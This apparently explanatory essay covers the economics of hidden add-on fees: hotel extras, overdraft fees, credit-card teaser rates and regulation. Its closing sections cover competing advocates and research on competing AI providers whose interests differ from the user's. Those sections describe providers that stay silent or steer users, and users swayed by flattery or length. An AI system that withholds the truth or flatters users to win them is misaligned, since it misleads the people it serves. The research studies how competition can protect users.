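Buyers might also try to infer hidden charges from the prices they can see, which the hotel guests never did. Antler and Spiegler (2024) model buyers who do this, each with their own theory of how the market works. In their model, prices still respond to shocks in ways that would be impossible if buyers had rational expectations.

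### Teaching some of the buyers

A consumer agency can teach buyers without worrying about losing customers, but in the hotel example, cutting the naive share from 50% to 30% raised the price for everyone else and increased the waste. In *Add-on Pricing, Naive Consumers, and the Hidden Welfare Costs of Education*, Kosfeld and Schüwer (2011) work out when such a campaign does good if firms can also guess which customers are sophisticated and reveal a low add-on price only to them. A bank, for example, might offer a cheap fund to customers with a finance degree and an expensive one to everyone else.

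In the hotel example, where the fee is $20 and avoiding it costs $4, hotels that can't tell guests apart hide the fee when more than 20% of guests are naive. If hotels can correctly classify 70% of naive guests and 70% of the others, they disclose the fee to everyone only when fewer than about 10% are naive, and hide it from everyone only when more than about 37% are. Between those thresholds, they hide it only from guests they classify as naive.

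When hotels can classify guests, the same campaign cuts the waste from $2 per guest to $0.84, whereas it raised the waste to $2.80 when they couldn't classify anyone. Before the campaign, half the guests are naive and all hotels hide the fee. Afterwards, 30% are naive and hotels switch to selective disclosure. Guests who were already sophisticated still pay more, $97.48 instead of $94. Guests who stay naive pay $108.68 on average, compared with $110 before. They pay $113.48 if the hotel classifies them correctly and $97.48 if it mistakes them for sophisticated.

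If hotels can't classify guests and 70% are naive, a campaign has to reach more than 71% of the naive guests before hotels disclose the fee. A campaign that reaches only 70% of them leaves the fee hidden and raises the waste from $1.20 to $3.16 per guest. If 90% are naive and the campaign reaches 40% of those, even the guests who started out naive lose as a group, because their average payment rises from $102 to $102.80. Those who learned about the fee pay $93.20, and the rest pay $109.20.

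In the published version, *Add-on Pricing in Retail Financial Markets and the Fallacies of Consumer Education* (2017), Kosfeld and Schüwer conclude that education is more likely to lead banks to disclose selectively than fully. Education always helps those who learn from it, and the paper doesn't conclude that it is generally harmful. If it reaches enough people to make firms disclose to everyone, it also removes the waste and helps those who stay naive, but buyers who were already sophisticated lose their discount. In the hotel example with half the guests naive, the sophisticated guests would pay $100 instead of $94.

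In their model, paying firms to be honest works better than paying buyers. If the government subsidises guests who buy the add-on, hotels raise its price. With half the guests naive and no classification, paying hotels $6 per guest to be honest would be enough to make them disclose the fee and charge only $4 for the add-on, which removes the waste.

Informing buyers can also reduce the number of sellers. In *Regulation of Charlatans in High-Skill Professions*, a government that tells buyers who is competent drives out every charlatan, but buyers end up worse off because the remaining professionals face less competition and raise prices by more than the better service is worth.

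### The conditions side by side

| Condition | When it favours hiding | When it favours honesty | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a taught buyer avoid the charge cheaply? | Yes: the buyer takes a rival's discount and skips the charge | No: avoiding it costs more than the discount saves, but less than the charge | Gabaix and Laibson |
| Does the firm that teaches keep the customer? | No: the customer goes to a rival or a better product, or buys nothing | Yes, at a margin larger than its profit from hiding | Gabaix and Laibson; Heidhues and colleagues |
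| Is there a floor under the advertised price? | Yes: firms keep the hidden profit and would lose it | No: there is less to lose, though hiding can still persist | Heidhues and colleagues |
| How many buyers are naive? | Many | Few, unless the product is worth less than it costs or a better one draws off the sophisticated buyers | Kosfeld and Schüwer; Heidhues and colleagues |
| Can rivals copy a new trick? | Yes, with a floor: copying gives rivals a reason to stay silent | Yes, without a floor: copying removes the reason to invent it | Heidhues and colleagues |
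| Do buyers learn from experience? | Slowly, or firms invent new charges faster | Quickly, after paying only a few times | Gabaix and Laibson |

### Reputation, repeat purchase and honest entrants

These models leave out much of what protects buyers in ordinary markets. A customer who has paid a hidden charge can leave and warn others, and a new firm can make honesty its selling point. A defender of competition could fairly object that exploitation lasts in the models partly because buyers have so few ways to respond.

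The objection is strongest on reputation. In the models of price floors, sampling and education, firms set their prices once, so no firm loses future business by cheating today's customers. These models therefore can't show that exploitation survives a bad reputation. Spiegler does consider what would happen if larger firms generated more anecdotes. Customers would judge those firms more accurately, so a firm that profits from their mistakes might make its offer less attractive to stay small.

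Repeat purchase can help end exploitation or help it last. It gives buyers a chance to learn, as Gabaix and Laibson allow. Spiegler accepts that bank customers may eventually learn all the fees, but expects them to rely on a partial picture for a long time. In a model by Johnen (2015), a firm also learns from repeat purchases which of its customers are naive. Competition is softer because rivals lack this information, and buyers gain from a policy that gives every firm the same customer data.

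In Heidhues and colleagues' model, an honest entrant ends the deception when the product is worth its cost and no better one is available. Even without a price floor, a firm with lower costs gains by revealing hidden charges if its rivals are better at collecting them. Spiegler's model is less favorable to an honest entrant, because in a market of more than three banks, a bank that divided every service in the same way would earn less than its rivals.

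Inderst and Obradovits, in *Excessive Competition for Headline Prices*, find that when buyers focus too much on advertised prices, competition can push firms into offering low quality, and more competition makes this worse. When competition is combined with effective consumer protection, high-quality firms have enough reason to reveal hidden charges themselves.

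## What markets show: overdrafts, teaser rates and hidden fees

Economists have tested parts of these models on real customers, mostly in consumer banking. Overdraft fees are the closest match to the hotel's extras. An overdraft occurs when a bank pays a transaction that takes an account below zero, in effect lending the customer the difference. American banks have often charged about $35 each time, however small the shortfall, while advertising the account itself as free. According to an article from the Institute for New Economic Thinking, people choose a bank by its reputation, branches and savings rates, and probably don't think about overdraft fees.

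A minority of customers pays most overdraft fees. Aaron Klein's *Getting over overdraft* (Brookings, 2022) cites a consultancy's estimate that a heavy overdrafter brought a bank about $720 a year in profit on a basic account, compared with $57 from a customer who never overdrew. By that estimate, the bank made a small profit even on customers who avoided the fees, whereas the hotel in the hotel model loses money on guests who avoid its fee.

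### A discount that failed to sell overdrafts

In *Unshrouding*, Alan, Cemalcilar and colleagues tested whether customers underestimate the cost of overdrafts and whether a bank gains by mentioning it. They worked with Yapi Kredi, one of Turkey's five largest banks, which charged 60% annual interest on overdrafts. Credit cards were usually much cheaper. Turkish banks' websites and cash machines highlighted a balance that included the unused overdraft, so customers could easily overdraw without noticing. The banks' promotions sometimes offered discounts on overdraft interest but never stated the rate.

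Between September and December 2012, the bank sent randomly assigned text messages to 108,000 customers who had an overdraft facility but hadn't used it for three months. Half got an offer of 50% off overdraft interest, in some cases combined with a discount for using a debit card or paying bills automatically. A sixth got a reminder that they could overdraw, with no mention of price. The remaining third got a message about only the debit-card or bill-payment discounts.

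About 31% of customers overdrew during the experiment. Those who received the half-price offer were 1.2 percentage points less likely to do so than those who received the reminder. A lower price normally increases sales, so Alan and colleagues conclude that the offer drew attention to the cost of overdrafts, and that this outweighed the saving. The drop was largest, at 1.7 points, when the message also mentioned debit cards, which can cause overdrafts, and was 0.7 points, too small to distinguish from zero, when the offer stood alone. The discounts on debit cards and bill payments did not backfire.

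Much of the 1.2-point gap came from the reminder, which raised overdrafts by about 0.9 points compared with messages that didn't mention them. By these estimates, customers with the half-price offer overdrew only about 0.3 points less than customers whose messages were about something else. The evidence is therefore stronger that the discount did not increase borrowing than that it reduced it. No message stated the 60% rate, because the bank considered that too far from normal practice. A blunt warning might have had a larger effect.

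The result was bad for the bank, which halved its price and gained no borrowers. Alan and colleagues also found no sign that customers kept more money in their accounts instead. This supports the part of the curse of debiasing that says a customer who thinks about the charge becomes less profitable. The messages went only to the bank's own customers, so the study doesn't test the other part. A bank that advertised cheap overdrafts to everyone might still have won customers from its rivals.

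Some of the high price may be due to collusion among those rivals, which Gabaix and Laibson's model does not include. In July 2013, the Turkish Competition Authority fined twelve banks for fixing the prices of loans, including overdrafts.

The effects faded within about two months of the last message. They came from customers who received several messages, and a single message had no detectable effect. Unlike the honest hotel, a Turkish bank would have had to keep sending its messages, and its rivals could have responded with reminders that overdrafts were available, which had the opposite effect on customers.

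Attention lasted longer in an American study, Stango and Zinman's *Limited and Varying Consumer Attention* (2014), which used transaction records from a panel of consumers who often received surveys, some of them about overdrafts. People were less likely to pay an overdraft fee in the month they took an overdraft survey, and taking several such surveys reduced overdrafts for up to two years. The effect was clear among people with less education and financial knowledge. They made fewer debit payments when their balance was low and cancelled automatic withdrawals. In the hotel model's terms, e was small, meaning that people could avoid the fee fairly easily once they had thought about it. Survey assignment was not random, so the result depends on the people who took different surveys being otherwise alike.

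Warnings from the bank seem to do less. PNC, a large American bank, estimated that customers who received low-balance alerts cancelled or delayed only about 1% of payments. Klein suggests that they may have wanted the payments to go through regardless of the fee, or expected to have the money in time.

### Which households received the teaser rates

In Kosfeld and Schüwer's model, firms hide charges selectively if they can guess which customers are naive. Ru and Schoar (2020), in *Do Credit Card Companies Screen for Behavioral Biases?*, looked for this behavior in more than 1.3 million credit-card offers. According to Agarwal (2017), who discussed the paper at a conference, the offers were letters sent to representative American households between 1999 and 2011. Ru and Schoar recorded each offer's terms and design, including font sizes and photographs.

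Card issuers offered less-educated households lower introductory interest rates but higher fees for paying late or exceeding the credit limit. Cards that earned air miles went mainly to the most educated households and relied much less on such fees. Ru and Schoar also found that issuers obscured the unattractive terms through placement in the letter, small type or complicated language, and were more likely to send the offers with the most obscured terms to less-educated people.

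Even among borrowers of the same type, cards with low introductory rates had higher fees later. This matches the hotel's combination of a cheap room and expensive extras. Some of the difference between households could reflect risk, since a lender may want higher late fees from people who are more likely to miss payments. But risk doesn't explain why the fees were in smaller type. The study covers the offers issuers sent, so it can't show how much each household paid or how many recipients understood the terms.

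Missed payments are still concentrated on store cards. Robinson, Russel and Shi (2025), in *Behavioral Cross-Selling*, found that these cards held 17% of the balances in their American credit-bureau data but accounted for 45% of missed minimum payments, which trigger late fees. Several large retailers' earnings from card partnerships exceeded their total operating income. The paper's theory is that retailers use their contact with shoppers to sell them a product that makes money when they forget to pay.

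### Charges that buyers can't avoid

Online buyers usually can't avoid a shipping charge by planning ahead. A buyer who learns about the charge therefore can't take a rival's discount and avoid the charge, so the curse of debiasing shouldn't apply. Brown, Hossain and Morgan (2010), in *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression*, varied the size and visibility of shipping charges in online auctions. When the charge was hidden, raising it increased the seller's total revenue, because bidders didn't lower their bids enough to compensate. The number of bidders didn't explain the result. In an earlier version, Hossain and Morgan reported that the gain from shifting part of the price into shipping disappeared when they made the charge explicit.

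A seller with a low shipping charge, however, earned more by disclosing it. At least some bidders must have expected a higher charge when none was disclosed, as rational buyers would. Because bidders also underreacted to high hidden charges, the auctions contained evidence for both views of buyers.

In an experiment with millions of shoppers on a ticket-resale website, some saw the full price from the start and others saw the fees only at the end. The second group was more likely to buy tickets. Hiding fees at first can therefore benefit a seller even when every buyer sees the full price before paying. By the time the fees appear, the buyer has chosen a seat and would have to start searching again to find another.

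A Federal Trade Commission rule that took effect in May 2025 requires sellers of live-event tickets and short-term lodging to include mandatory fees in the prices they advertise. Because the rule applies to every seller, none loses sales by being the first to show a higher price. The rule wouldn't cover the parking and phone calls in Gabaix and Laibson's hotel example, because those extras are optional.

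### A legal limit on credit-card fees

In 2009, the Credit Card Accountability Responsibility and Disclosure Act restricted late fees and fees for exceeding a credit limit. Agarwal, Chomsisengphet, Mahoney and Stroebel (2015) studied its effects in *Regulating Consumer Financial Products*, using data on 160 million accounts. They compared consumer cards with small-business cards, which the law didn't cover. The limits on fees reduced borrowing costs by 1.6% of average balances a year, and by more than 5.3% for people with credit scores below 660. They estimated that the limits saved borrowers a total of $11.9 billion a year.

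They found no evidence that issuers raised interest charges or lent less to make up for the lost fees. If competition had been returning the fee income to customers through lower visible prices, limiting the fees should have raised those prices. Heidhues and colleagues' model with a price floor fits the result better, because in that model a limit on the fee reduces issuers' profit. Other kinds of market power could produce the same result, and the comparison can't distinguish between these explanations.

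The law also required card bills to show the monthly payment that would clear the debt in 36 months and how much interest this would save. Slightly more people began paying that amount, but the economists detected no change in payments overall.

### Why American overdraft fees fell

Overdraft fees also fell sharply without a new law, which is the best evidence in this area for those who trust competition. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, tracked reported revenue from overdraft fees and nonsufficient-funds fees, which banks charge when they refuse a payment. *Overdraft/NSF Revenue in 2023 down more than 50% versus pre-pandemic levels* shows that this revenue fell from $11.96 billion in 2019 to $5.83 billion in 2023 at banks with more than $1 billion in assets. The decline in 2020 and 2021 probably came mostly from pandemic payments that raised people's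 balances. Banks' own policy changes began to take effect at the end of 2021.

| Bank | Fee revenue, 2019 ($m) | Fee revenue, 2023 ($m) | Change | Main policy changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital One | 154 | 1 | about −100% | Ended both kinds of fee |
| Citibank | 109 | 2 | −98% | Ended both kinds of fee |
| Bank of America | 1,563 | 140 | −91% | Cut the overdraft fee to $10 and ended fees for refused payments |
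| JPMorgan Chase | 2,061 | 1,104 | −46% | Added a $50 cushion and a day's grace, and ended fees for refused payments |
| Regions | 373 | 211 | −43% | Added a day's grace and ended fees for refused payments |
| Woodforest | 155 | 123 | −21% | Ended fees for refused payments |

Banks did not obviously recover the lost overdraft revenue elsewhere. Their revenue from account maintenance and ATM fees was $5.99 billion in 2019 and $6.04 billion in 2023, and the banks that gave up the most overdraft revenue were not consistently the ones that raised other fees. The CFPB's figures leave out other possible sources, such as paying less interest on deposits. Klein notes that customers will also pay for the small loans some banks introduced in place of overdrafts.

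Competition from online firms is one explanation. Bank Director reports that firms such as Chime heavily advertise their lack of overdraft fees, and that customers can now switch banks without leaving home. *Is the Era of Overdraft Fees Over?* (Neely, 2023), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, states that competition "arguably has affected overdraft practices more than anything else" (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2023). The consultancy Curinos found that challengers with friendlier overdraft terms had improved their recruitment of new customers by 40% since 2017, while institutions that kept the old terms had lost ground (reported in BankBeat). Those challengers probably differed in other ways too, including better apps and lower costs.

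If the Curinos figures reflect the fees themselves, they count against Gabaix and Laibson's model, in which an honest firm attracts no customers. Unlike that firm, a digital bank with low overheads may be able to offer a free account without overdraft income, which would make it the kind of low-cost firm that gains from honesty in Heidhues and colleagues' model.

But the digital banks were tiny compared with the banks that made the cuts, and regulators were applying pressure at the same time. Senators questioned bank executives in public, and the CFPB published research on who paid the fees. In June 2022, the CFPB was examining more than 20 banks' overdraft practices, according to S&P Global's *Banks change overdraft policies amid competition, regulatory pressure* (2022). Banks also agreed to refund more than $240 million in fees after the CFPB increased its scrutiny that year. Conversable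 Economist finds it odd that banks would give up billions of dollars a year because of warnings and bad publicity, and calls the decline "something of a mystery." Klein also says it is hard to tell which pressure mattered.

The drop in fee revenue between 2019 and 2023 was concentrated in large banks, which suggests that regulators had more to do with it than competitors did. Eight large banks account for three quarters of the drop, while banks that had collected less than $10 million in 2021 reduced their fee revenue by only about 7%. A digital competitor can recruit a small bank's customers as easily as a large bank's, but the CFPB directly supervises only institutions with more than $10 billion in assets. This evidence is not decisive, because small banks may also have more loyal customers or a greater need for the money.

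Banks with the least to lose generally cut overdraft fees the most. Klein points out that Citibank and Capital One had collected relatively little in overdraft fees before abolishing them, and that Bank of America's fees were low per account. First National Bank Texas, whose overdraft revenue exceeded its total profit for seven years, cut that revenue by only 23%. Heidhues and colleagues' model implies the same pattern, since a firm with a small share of the hidden profit gives up little by being honest.

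The cuts also came close together. Fox and Portes (2022) report that JPMorgan Chase announced changes in December 2021, and that Wells Fargo and Bank of America both followed on January 11, 2022. Conversable Economist suggests that political warnings may have led a few banks to act, and that competition may have led the rest to follow. This would fit a market with two stable outcomes, where outside pressure could shift banks from one to the other even if none wanted to go first.

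### Who gained from the cuts

A $50 cushion or a day's grace is most useful to customers who are only slightly short or can quickly find the money. At PNC, 63% of customers who ended the day below zero corrected the shortfall in time, on average within 13 hours. *Bank Fees and Household Financial Well-Being* (Pagel, Sridhar and Williams, 2026) uses individual transaction records to examine who benefited when several large banks changed their fee policies. When banks abolished fees for refused payments, households at every income level paid less. When banks relaxed their overdraft rules, only wealthier households paid lower overdraft fees. Those households also later paid less in late fees and interest and used fewer payday loans.

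Pagel and colleagues try to isolate the effect of the policy changes on overdraft fees, and they find a reduction of about 4.9%, according to Money (2026). The CFPB estimates a much larger fall, of roughly $4 billion in overdraft fees alone between 2019 and 2023, but it compares revenue without adjusting for changes in the number of accounts or how people used them. If the lower estimate is nearer the truth, most of the fall in overdraft fees had causes other than the policy changes.

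### What happened when the pressure eased

American regulators first tried requiring consent, through a 2009 Federal Reserve rule that bars banks from charging overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-time debit-card purchases unless the customer has agreed. Saunders and Sanchez-Adams (2026) argue in *The $12 Billion Overdraft Trap* that banks manipulated people into agreeing. Whatever the reason, overdraft revenue stayed between $11 billion and $12 billion a year from 2015 to 2019.

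In December 2024, the CFPB issued a much stronger rule for institutions with at least $10 billion in assets. The rule let them charge $5 for an overdraft, charge more if their costs justified it, or treat the overdraft as a loan and disclose its terms as they would for other loans. The CFPB expected the rule to save customers up to $5 billion a year. Congress overturned it in 2025, before it took effect, and barred the CFPB from issuing a substantially similar rule without new legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congress Repeals CFPB's Overdraft Rule* (2025). French Hill, who chairs the House Financial Services Committee, argued that "competition and innovation, not government-mandated price caps" were the best way to keep financial services affordable, Fortune (2025) reported.

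Supporters of the repeal had some evidence. Dlugosz, Melzer and Morgan found that when regulators relaxed limits on overdraft fees, banks raised their fees but also covered more overdrafts and offered more accounts. More low-income households opened accounts as well. In this case, some of the fee income reached customers through easier access to accounts. A bank that already offers free accounts can't easily lower the price further, but it can accept customers it would previously have turned away. The credit-card study found no matching loss of credit when the law limited fees, so the effect of a cap seems to differ between products.

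The CFPB also withdrew guidance on surprise overdraft fees, and the agency that oversees credit unions stopped collecting data on their overdraft income. If banks had kept fees down only because they feared regulators, fees should have rebounded. The National Consumer Law Center's *Overdraft Fees Rising In Absence of CFPB Rule* (2026) reports that revenue from the fees at the 20 largest consumer banks was 6.2% higher in 2025 than in 2023. That increase is small compared with the earlier fall, and prices in general rose by roughly as much over those two years, though the center, which campaigns for limits on the fees, presents it as a reversal. USAA, which started charging overdraft fees only in late 2023, had the largest percentage increase.

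Some banks have begun to backtrack. BMO, which had cut its fee from $36 to $15, raised it to $20 in 2026 and now lets customers overdraw by only $20 without a fee, down from $50. Capital One, Citibank and Ally still charge no overdraft fee. As of June 2026, the center was urging states to adopt their own $5 limit, although federal law restricts states' power over national banks.

Most of the cuts have survived. Competition may be holding fees down, or the market may have settled into a new pattern after regulators pushed it there. It's also too early to rule out that the fees will slowly return. Banks may be waiting to see what their rivals do, or may expect a future government to revive the pressure.

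### Mistakes, or no cheaper way to borrow

These explanations assume that overdraft fees come mainly from customers' mistakes. In a CFPB survey from 2022 and 2023, cited by Saunders and Sanchez-Adams, 43% of people in households that had paid an overdraft fee said the most recent one surprised them. Another 35% had thought it possible, and 22% had expected it. But these percentages don't show how much of the revenue comes from mistakes, because a small group pays most of the fees. In 2017, the CFPB found that 9% of accounts, whose holders overdrew more than ten times a year, paid 79% of overdraft and nonsufficient-funds fees.

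In Gabaix and Laibson's account of repeat purchases, people who pay a fee that often should learn to avoid it. Some may keep forgetting, as the Turkish customers did. Others may know the price and pay it because nobody will lend to them more cheaply. The New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2025), reported on a February 2023 survey of about 1,000 household heads. Once the researchers accounted for credit scores, people's other social and economic characteristics did not help predict who overdrew.

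The CFPB found that most people who paid overdraft fees still had credit available on a card, which would usually have been much cheaper, so their overdrafts look like mistakes. But frequent overdrafters, who pay most of the fees, were much more likely to have no card credit left. A competitor can win their business by offering a cheaper loan, without correcting any error. By January 2023, six of the eight largest American banks offered small loans. The revenue figures don't show how many customers stopped overdrawing because they noticed the cost and how many because they found a cheaper loan.

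## What rival advocates reveal to a judge

A lawyer, a lobbyist or an AI system in a debate offers a judge only evidence and argument, whereas a bank that exposes a rival's hidden fees still has to win customers with a bank account of its own. Economists have studied when competition between such advocates brings out the truth. Their answers are mostly encouraging, but most assume that the judge draws the right conclusion from whatever the advocates produce.

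### Evidence that advocates can hide but not fake

Rational buyers assume that a hidden price is high, which pushes sellers to disclose it. A judge can likewise assume that whatever an advocate withholds is unfavorable to that advocate. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) showed that rivalry between advocates can protect even a judge who isn't suspicious enough to assume this.

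Suppose an arbitrator has to award a claimant the cost of some damage, which the full records of invoices and refunds put at $60,000. Both sides can withhold documents but can't forge them. If the claimant shows only the invoices and the arbitrator is about to award $80,000, the other side will produce the refunds. If the award is heading for $40,000, the claimant will produce the missing invoices. At any figure except $60,000, one side wants to correct the arbitrator and has the documents to prove its point, so the arbitrator only has to read them.

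This works because the two sides want opposite things. If an absent insurer were paying, both might prefer a high award, and then neither would mention the refunds.

Gentzkow and Kamenica, in *Competition in Persuasion* (2016), study advocates who decide what to investigate before they know what they will find. In their model, adding advocates doesn't reduce the judge's information as long as each advocate can, on its own, reveal any further information that any of them could. Without that condition, adding advocates can increase or reduce the judge's information.

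*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of this kind with a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. There are 300 defendants, 200 of whom are guilty. The judge wants correct verdicts and acquits when the odds are even. With no evidence, the judge convicts everyone, so a prosecutor who ignores the defence has no reason to investigate. A defence lawyer who ignores the prosecutor would choose a test that clears all 100 innocent defendants and also 100 guilty ones. The judge knows how the test works and sees that a cleared defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, so all 200 go free. That makes 100 wrong verdicts, the same number as with no evidence.

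A prosecutor who anticipates the defence's test will commission a complete one, which identifies the 100 guilty defendants whom the defence's test cleared. Convictions rise from 100 to 200, and every verdict is correct. The judge gains from hearing both lawyers only if they respond to each other.

Somebody also has to find the evidence. Dewatripont and Tirole explain in *Advocates* (1999) why two partisans may search more thoroughly than one neutral investigator if the investigator's pay can depend only on the decision and not on effort. Suppose evidence for expanding a factory and evidence for closing it each exist in half of all cases, independently of each other. If both are found, they cancel out and the factory stays as it is. An investigator who earns a bonus whenever the factory is expanded or closed will earn it half the time by searching for one kind of evidence. Searching for both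 also earns it half the time, because the second search is as likely to cancel a finding as to supply one. The investigator therefore gains nothing from the second search, unless they can hide one of two conflicting findings, which is worse. An advocate for expansion and an advocate for closure each have a reason to search, since a finding moves the decision their way whatever the opponent has found.

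### A judge who picks the best-fitting story

In *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021), advocates compete to explain facts that everyone already knows. The judge's predictable weakness is to adopt whichever explanation makes the facts most probable, without considering that the advocates chose their explanations after seeing the facts.

The paper's main example is an investor looking at an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. The investor starts out treating every chance of success from 0 to 100% as equally likely. In truth, the same chance applied to all five startups, which implies a 57% chance for the sixth. A promoter says that the entrepreneur changed after the second failure and that only the last three startups count, which implies 80%. The investor believes the promoter because this record has a probability of 8.3% under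 the promoter's explanation and only 1.7% under the true one.

A false story can't achieve just anything, however. Suppose an explanation raises the judge's belief in some claim from q to r. By Bayes' rule,

r = q × (probability of the facts if the claim is true) ÷ (overall probability of the facts).

The probability in the numerator is at most 1, so the overall probability of the facts is at most q/r. This limit on how well an explanation can fit the facts falls as the explanation moves the judge further.

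Schwartzstein and Sunderam illustrate this with a broker who wants a client to buy a mutual fund that has just had a good year. The client thinks 20% of such funds are good and will buy if persuaded that this one has a 50% chance of being good. Under any story that persuades the client to buy, the probability of the good year can be at most 40%. That is higher than the 35% probability under the client's own understanding of fund returns, so the broker can succeed, and can raise the client's belief that the fund is good as high as 57%. If the client initially thought only 10% of such funds were good, no story would persuade them to buy.

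A true explanation that involves a lot of luck can lose to a false one, because luck makes any particular record improbable. The business book *Good to Great* picked 11 companies for their 15 years of exceptional share performance and then looked for what they had in common. When the book came out, the story that these companies had changed fitted their returns eight times better than luck did. With nearly 20 more years of data, it fits 25% less well than luck. Later data can expose a false story, but a judge who has to decide now doesn't have them.

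The table shows how the investor's estimate for the sixth startup depends on who is arguing. In the last three rows, the investor will consider any explanation.

| Who argues | Investor's estimate |
|---|---|
| Nobody, and the investor uses the true explanation | 57% |
| A promoter who can only say that recent startups count | 80% |
| A promoter against a rival who gives the true explanation | up to 99% |
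| A promoter against a rival who wants the investor to reach 57% and will use any story that gets there | up to 76% |
| A promoter against a critic who wants the estimate as low as possible | 50% |

A truthful rival therefore loses badly. The rival in the fourth row does better by giving up on accuracy. There is a false explanation that also leads to 57% and fits the record 29 times better than the true one, so the promoter can't beat it by as much.

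In the last row, the promoter and the critic bring the investor's estimate back to 50%, where it was before the investor saw any record. Either of them can say that these results were bound to happen whatever the entrepreneur's ability. That explanation fits the results perfectly and gives the investor no reason to move from 50%. If the estimate rose above 50%, the critic would use this explanation, and if it fell below, the promoter would. Their competition therefore offsets the investor's bias, but the investor also learns nothing from the five results. The estimate is 7 points off, compared with up to 42 when the promoter competes only with the truth.

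Schwartzstein and Sunderam apply the same reasoning to a trial. If the evidence is entirely open to interpretation, the juror reaches the same verdict as without it. Evidence with only one possible reading still affects the verdict. Additional ambiguous evidence doesn't help the juror, and it hurts when there is only one persuader, who then has more to interpret.

The order of speaking can upset this balance. In one extension of the model, a prosecutor who speaks first, and whose account has time to sink in, can sometimes win over a juror who was leaning towards acquittal, and no reply from the defence will then work. Distrust is an imperfect remedy, because judges who demand a better fit from advocates with an obvious interest will react less to all evidence, including good evidence, and advocates can still mislead them.

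### Providers with different interests

Collina and colleagues return to a rational judge, in this case a user who consults several AI systems before acting. None of the companies that provide the systems shares the user's interests. Each wants to influence what the user does, whereas debaters want the judge to declare them the winner. Collina and colleagues ask when competition between the companies can still give the user what a perfectly aligned provider would.

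Suppose a doctor is choosing between drugs A and B, and only the AI systems can read the tests that show which is better. For one patient, A is worth 6 to the doctor and B is worth 4. The first AI provider has a deal with the maker of A and values the drugs at 9 and 1. The second has a deal with the maker of B and values them at 3 and 7. Each pair of numbers is a point on a graph. The convex hull of two points is the line segment between them, and the convex hull of three is a filled triangle. The doctor's point, (6, 4), is halfway between (9, 1) and (3, 7), so it lies in the providers' convex hull even though neither provider's point is close to it.

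If the doctor is about to prescribe B, learning the truth would make the doctor choose A instead. The first provider would gain 8 and the second would lose 4, which averages to the doctor's own gain of 2. An average can be positive only if at least one of the numbers in it is positive, so whenever the truth would help the doctor, at least one provider gains by telling it.

The general condition covers every action a and every state of the world y. Write u for the user's utility, U₁ to U_k for the utilities of the k providers, all between 0 and 1, and ε for the permitted error. The user's utility is approximately in the convex hull if there are weights w₁ to w_k, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

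|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + w_kU_k(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every a and y.

The constant is there because adding the same amount to every outcome doesn't change anyone's preferences. Each provider commits to a policy for answering questions, as a company does when it releases a model. The user sees the policies and responds in the way that is best for her. By the theorem, her expected utility in every equilibrium is at least what a perfectly aligned provider would give her, minus 2ε. The theorem also requires that it make no difference which provider adopts the most helpful policy, which is true if an aligned provider could teach the user her best action.

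In a second version of the theorem, the user tests all the systems and then uses only the one that serves her best on average. This version gives the same guarantee without the extra requirement.

Collina and colleagues tested whether the convex-hull condition is realistic. They told GPT-4.1-mini to judge 1,000 moral scenarios like an ordinary person with common sense, and used its scores to represent the user's. They then simulated 100 providers by giving the same model reworded versions of the instruction. The best weighted average of the providers had about 52% less squared error than the best single provider. On film ratings, where the target was the average rating from real viewers, the reduction was about 71%. Weighted combinations of nine language models also matched individual people's answers to opinion surveys better than the best single model did.

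These results show that the condition is easier to meet than the goal of aligning one model, but not that competition makes any provider honest. They measure average error, while the theorem requires a limit on the worst error.

In a separate set of simulations that did include strategy, Collina and colleagues calculated the equilibria of small games with up to six providers, whose preferences came from tables of numbers. The user never did worse than the theorem guarantees and often did much better. Adding a second provider brought a significant gain in most cases.

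### Many users and personalised models

A real provider serves many users who want different things. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) compares providers that can give each user a different policy with providers that must give everyone the same one, as happens when a company publishes a model's weights.

In the paper's example of how a common policy can fail, with numbers filled in, two users can each pick one of 11 options or do nothing. The right option is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and doing nothing is worth 0.1. A blind guess is worth only about 0.09, so an uninformed user does nothing. Both providers know the answer. The first gets 1/4 if user 1 is right and 3/4 if user 2 does nothing. The second gets the same payoffs with the users swapped. A provider that tells everyone the answer gets 1/4, but if both stay silent,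 each gets 3/4. They therefore stay silent, and each user gets 0.1 instead of 1.

With personalised models, the first provider tells user 1 and the second tells user 2. Both users now get a payoff of 1. Each provider gets 1/4, less than if both had kept quiet, but neither can gain by returning to silence on its own.

The paper proves this more generally. Suppose each provider's utility is a sum of separate parts, one for each user, and each user's utility is close to a weighted combination of the parts that concern her. With personalised models, every user then does nearly as well in every equilibrium as she would with an aligned provider that has only the information all the providers share. With a common policy for all users, the guarantee requires a stronger condition, that each provider's utility is a weighted combination of the users' utilities. Even then, adding one user with unusual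 preferences can remove the existing users' guarantee, which can't happen with personalised models.

In survey data, with demographic groups as the users and language models as the providers, the stronger condition had 30–40% more error than the weaker one. The weaker condition fitted some groups less well than others. Among political groups, the very conservative were consistently the hardest to match, as one would expect if the language models all lean away from them.

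Schwartzstein and Sunderam reach the opposite conclusion about personalised messages. Suppose the broker has a second client, who is more optimistic about the fund but already has a fairly good explanation for its returns. The broker can persuade both clients to buy with private messages but not with one public message, because any story the second client accepts raises the first client's belief to only 38%. Tailoring helps the persuader exploit each client's weakness. In the work by Collina and colleagues, users have no such weakness, and tailoring lets providers compete for each of them separately.

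### What the theorems assume about the user

The user in these theorems knows how each AI system behaves, asks it the best possible questions and draws the correct conclusions from its answers. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and call for methods that don't rely on "computationally implausible behavior".

One of their theorems allows for a less capable user. She reports her beliefs honestly in each conversation and then usually picks the action that looks best. The better an action looks, the more often she picks it. Her mistakes reduce her utility by at most ln(n)/λ on average, where n is the number of actions and λ measures how reliably she chooses. But these are random errors around correct beliefs, so no provider can exploit them.

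The proof for the version in which the user picks one system relies on her switching to any provider that becomes more helpful, and a bias undermines that step. As with the honest hotel, a provider that improves may not win a user who judges helpfulness by length or flattery, and then it has no reason to improve.

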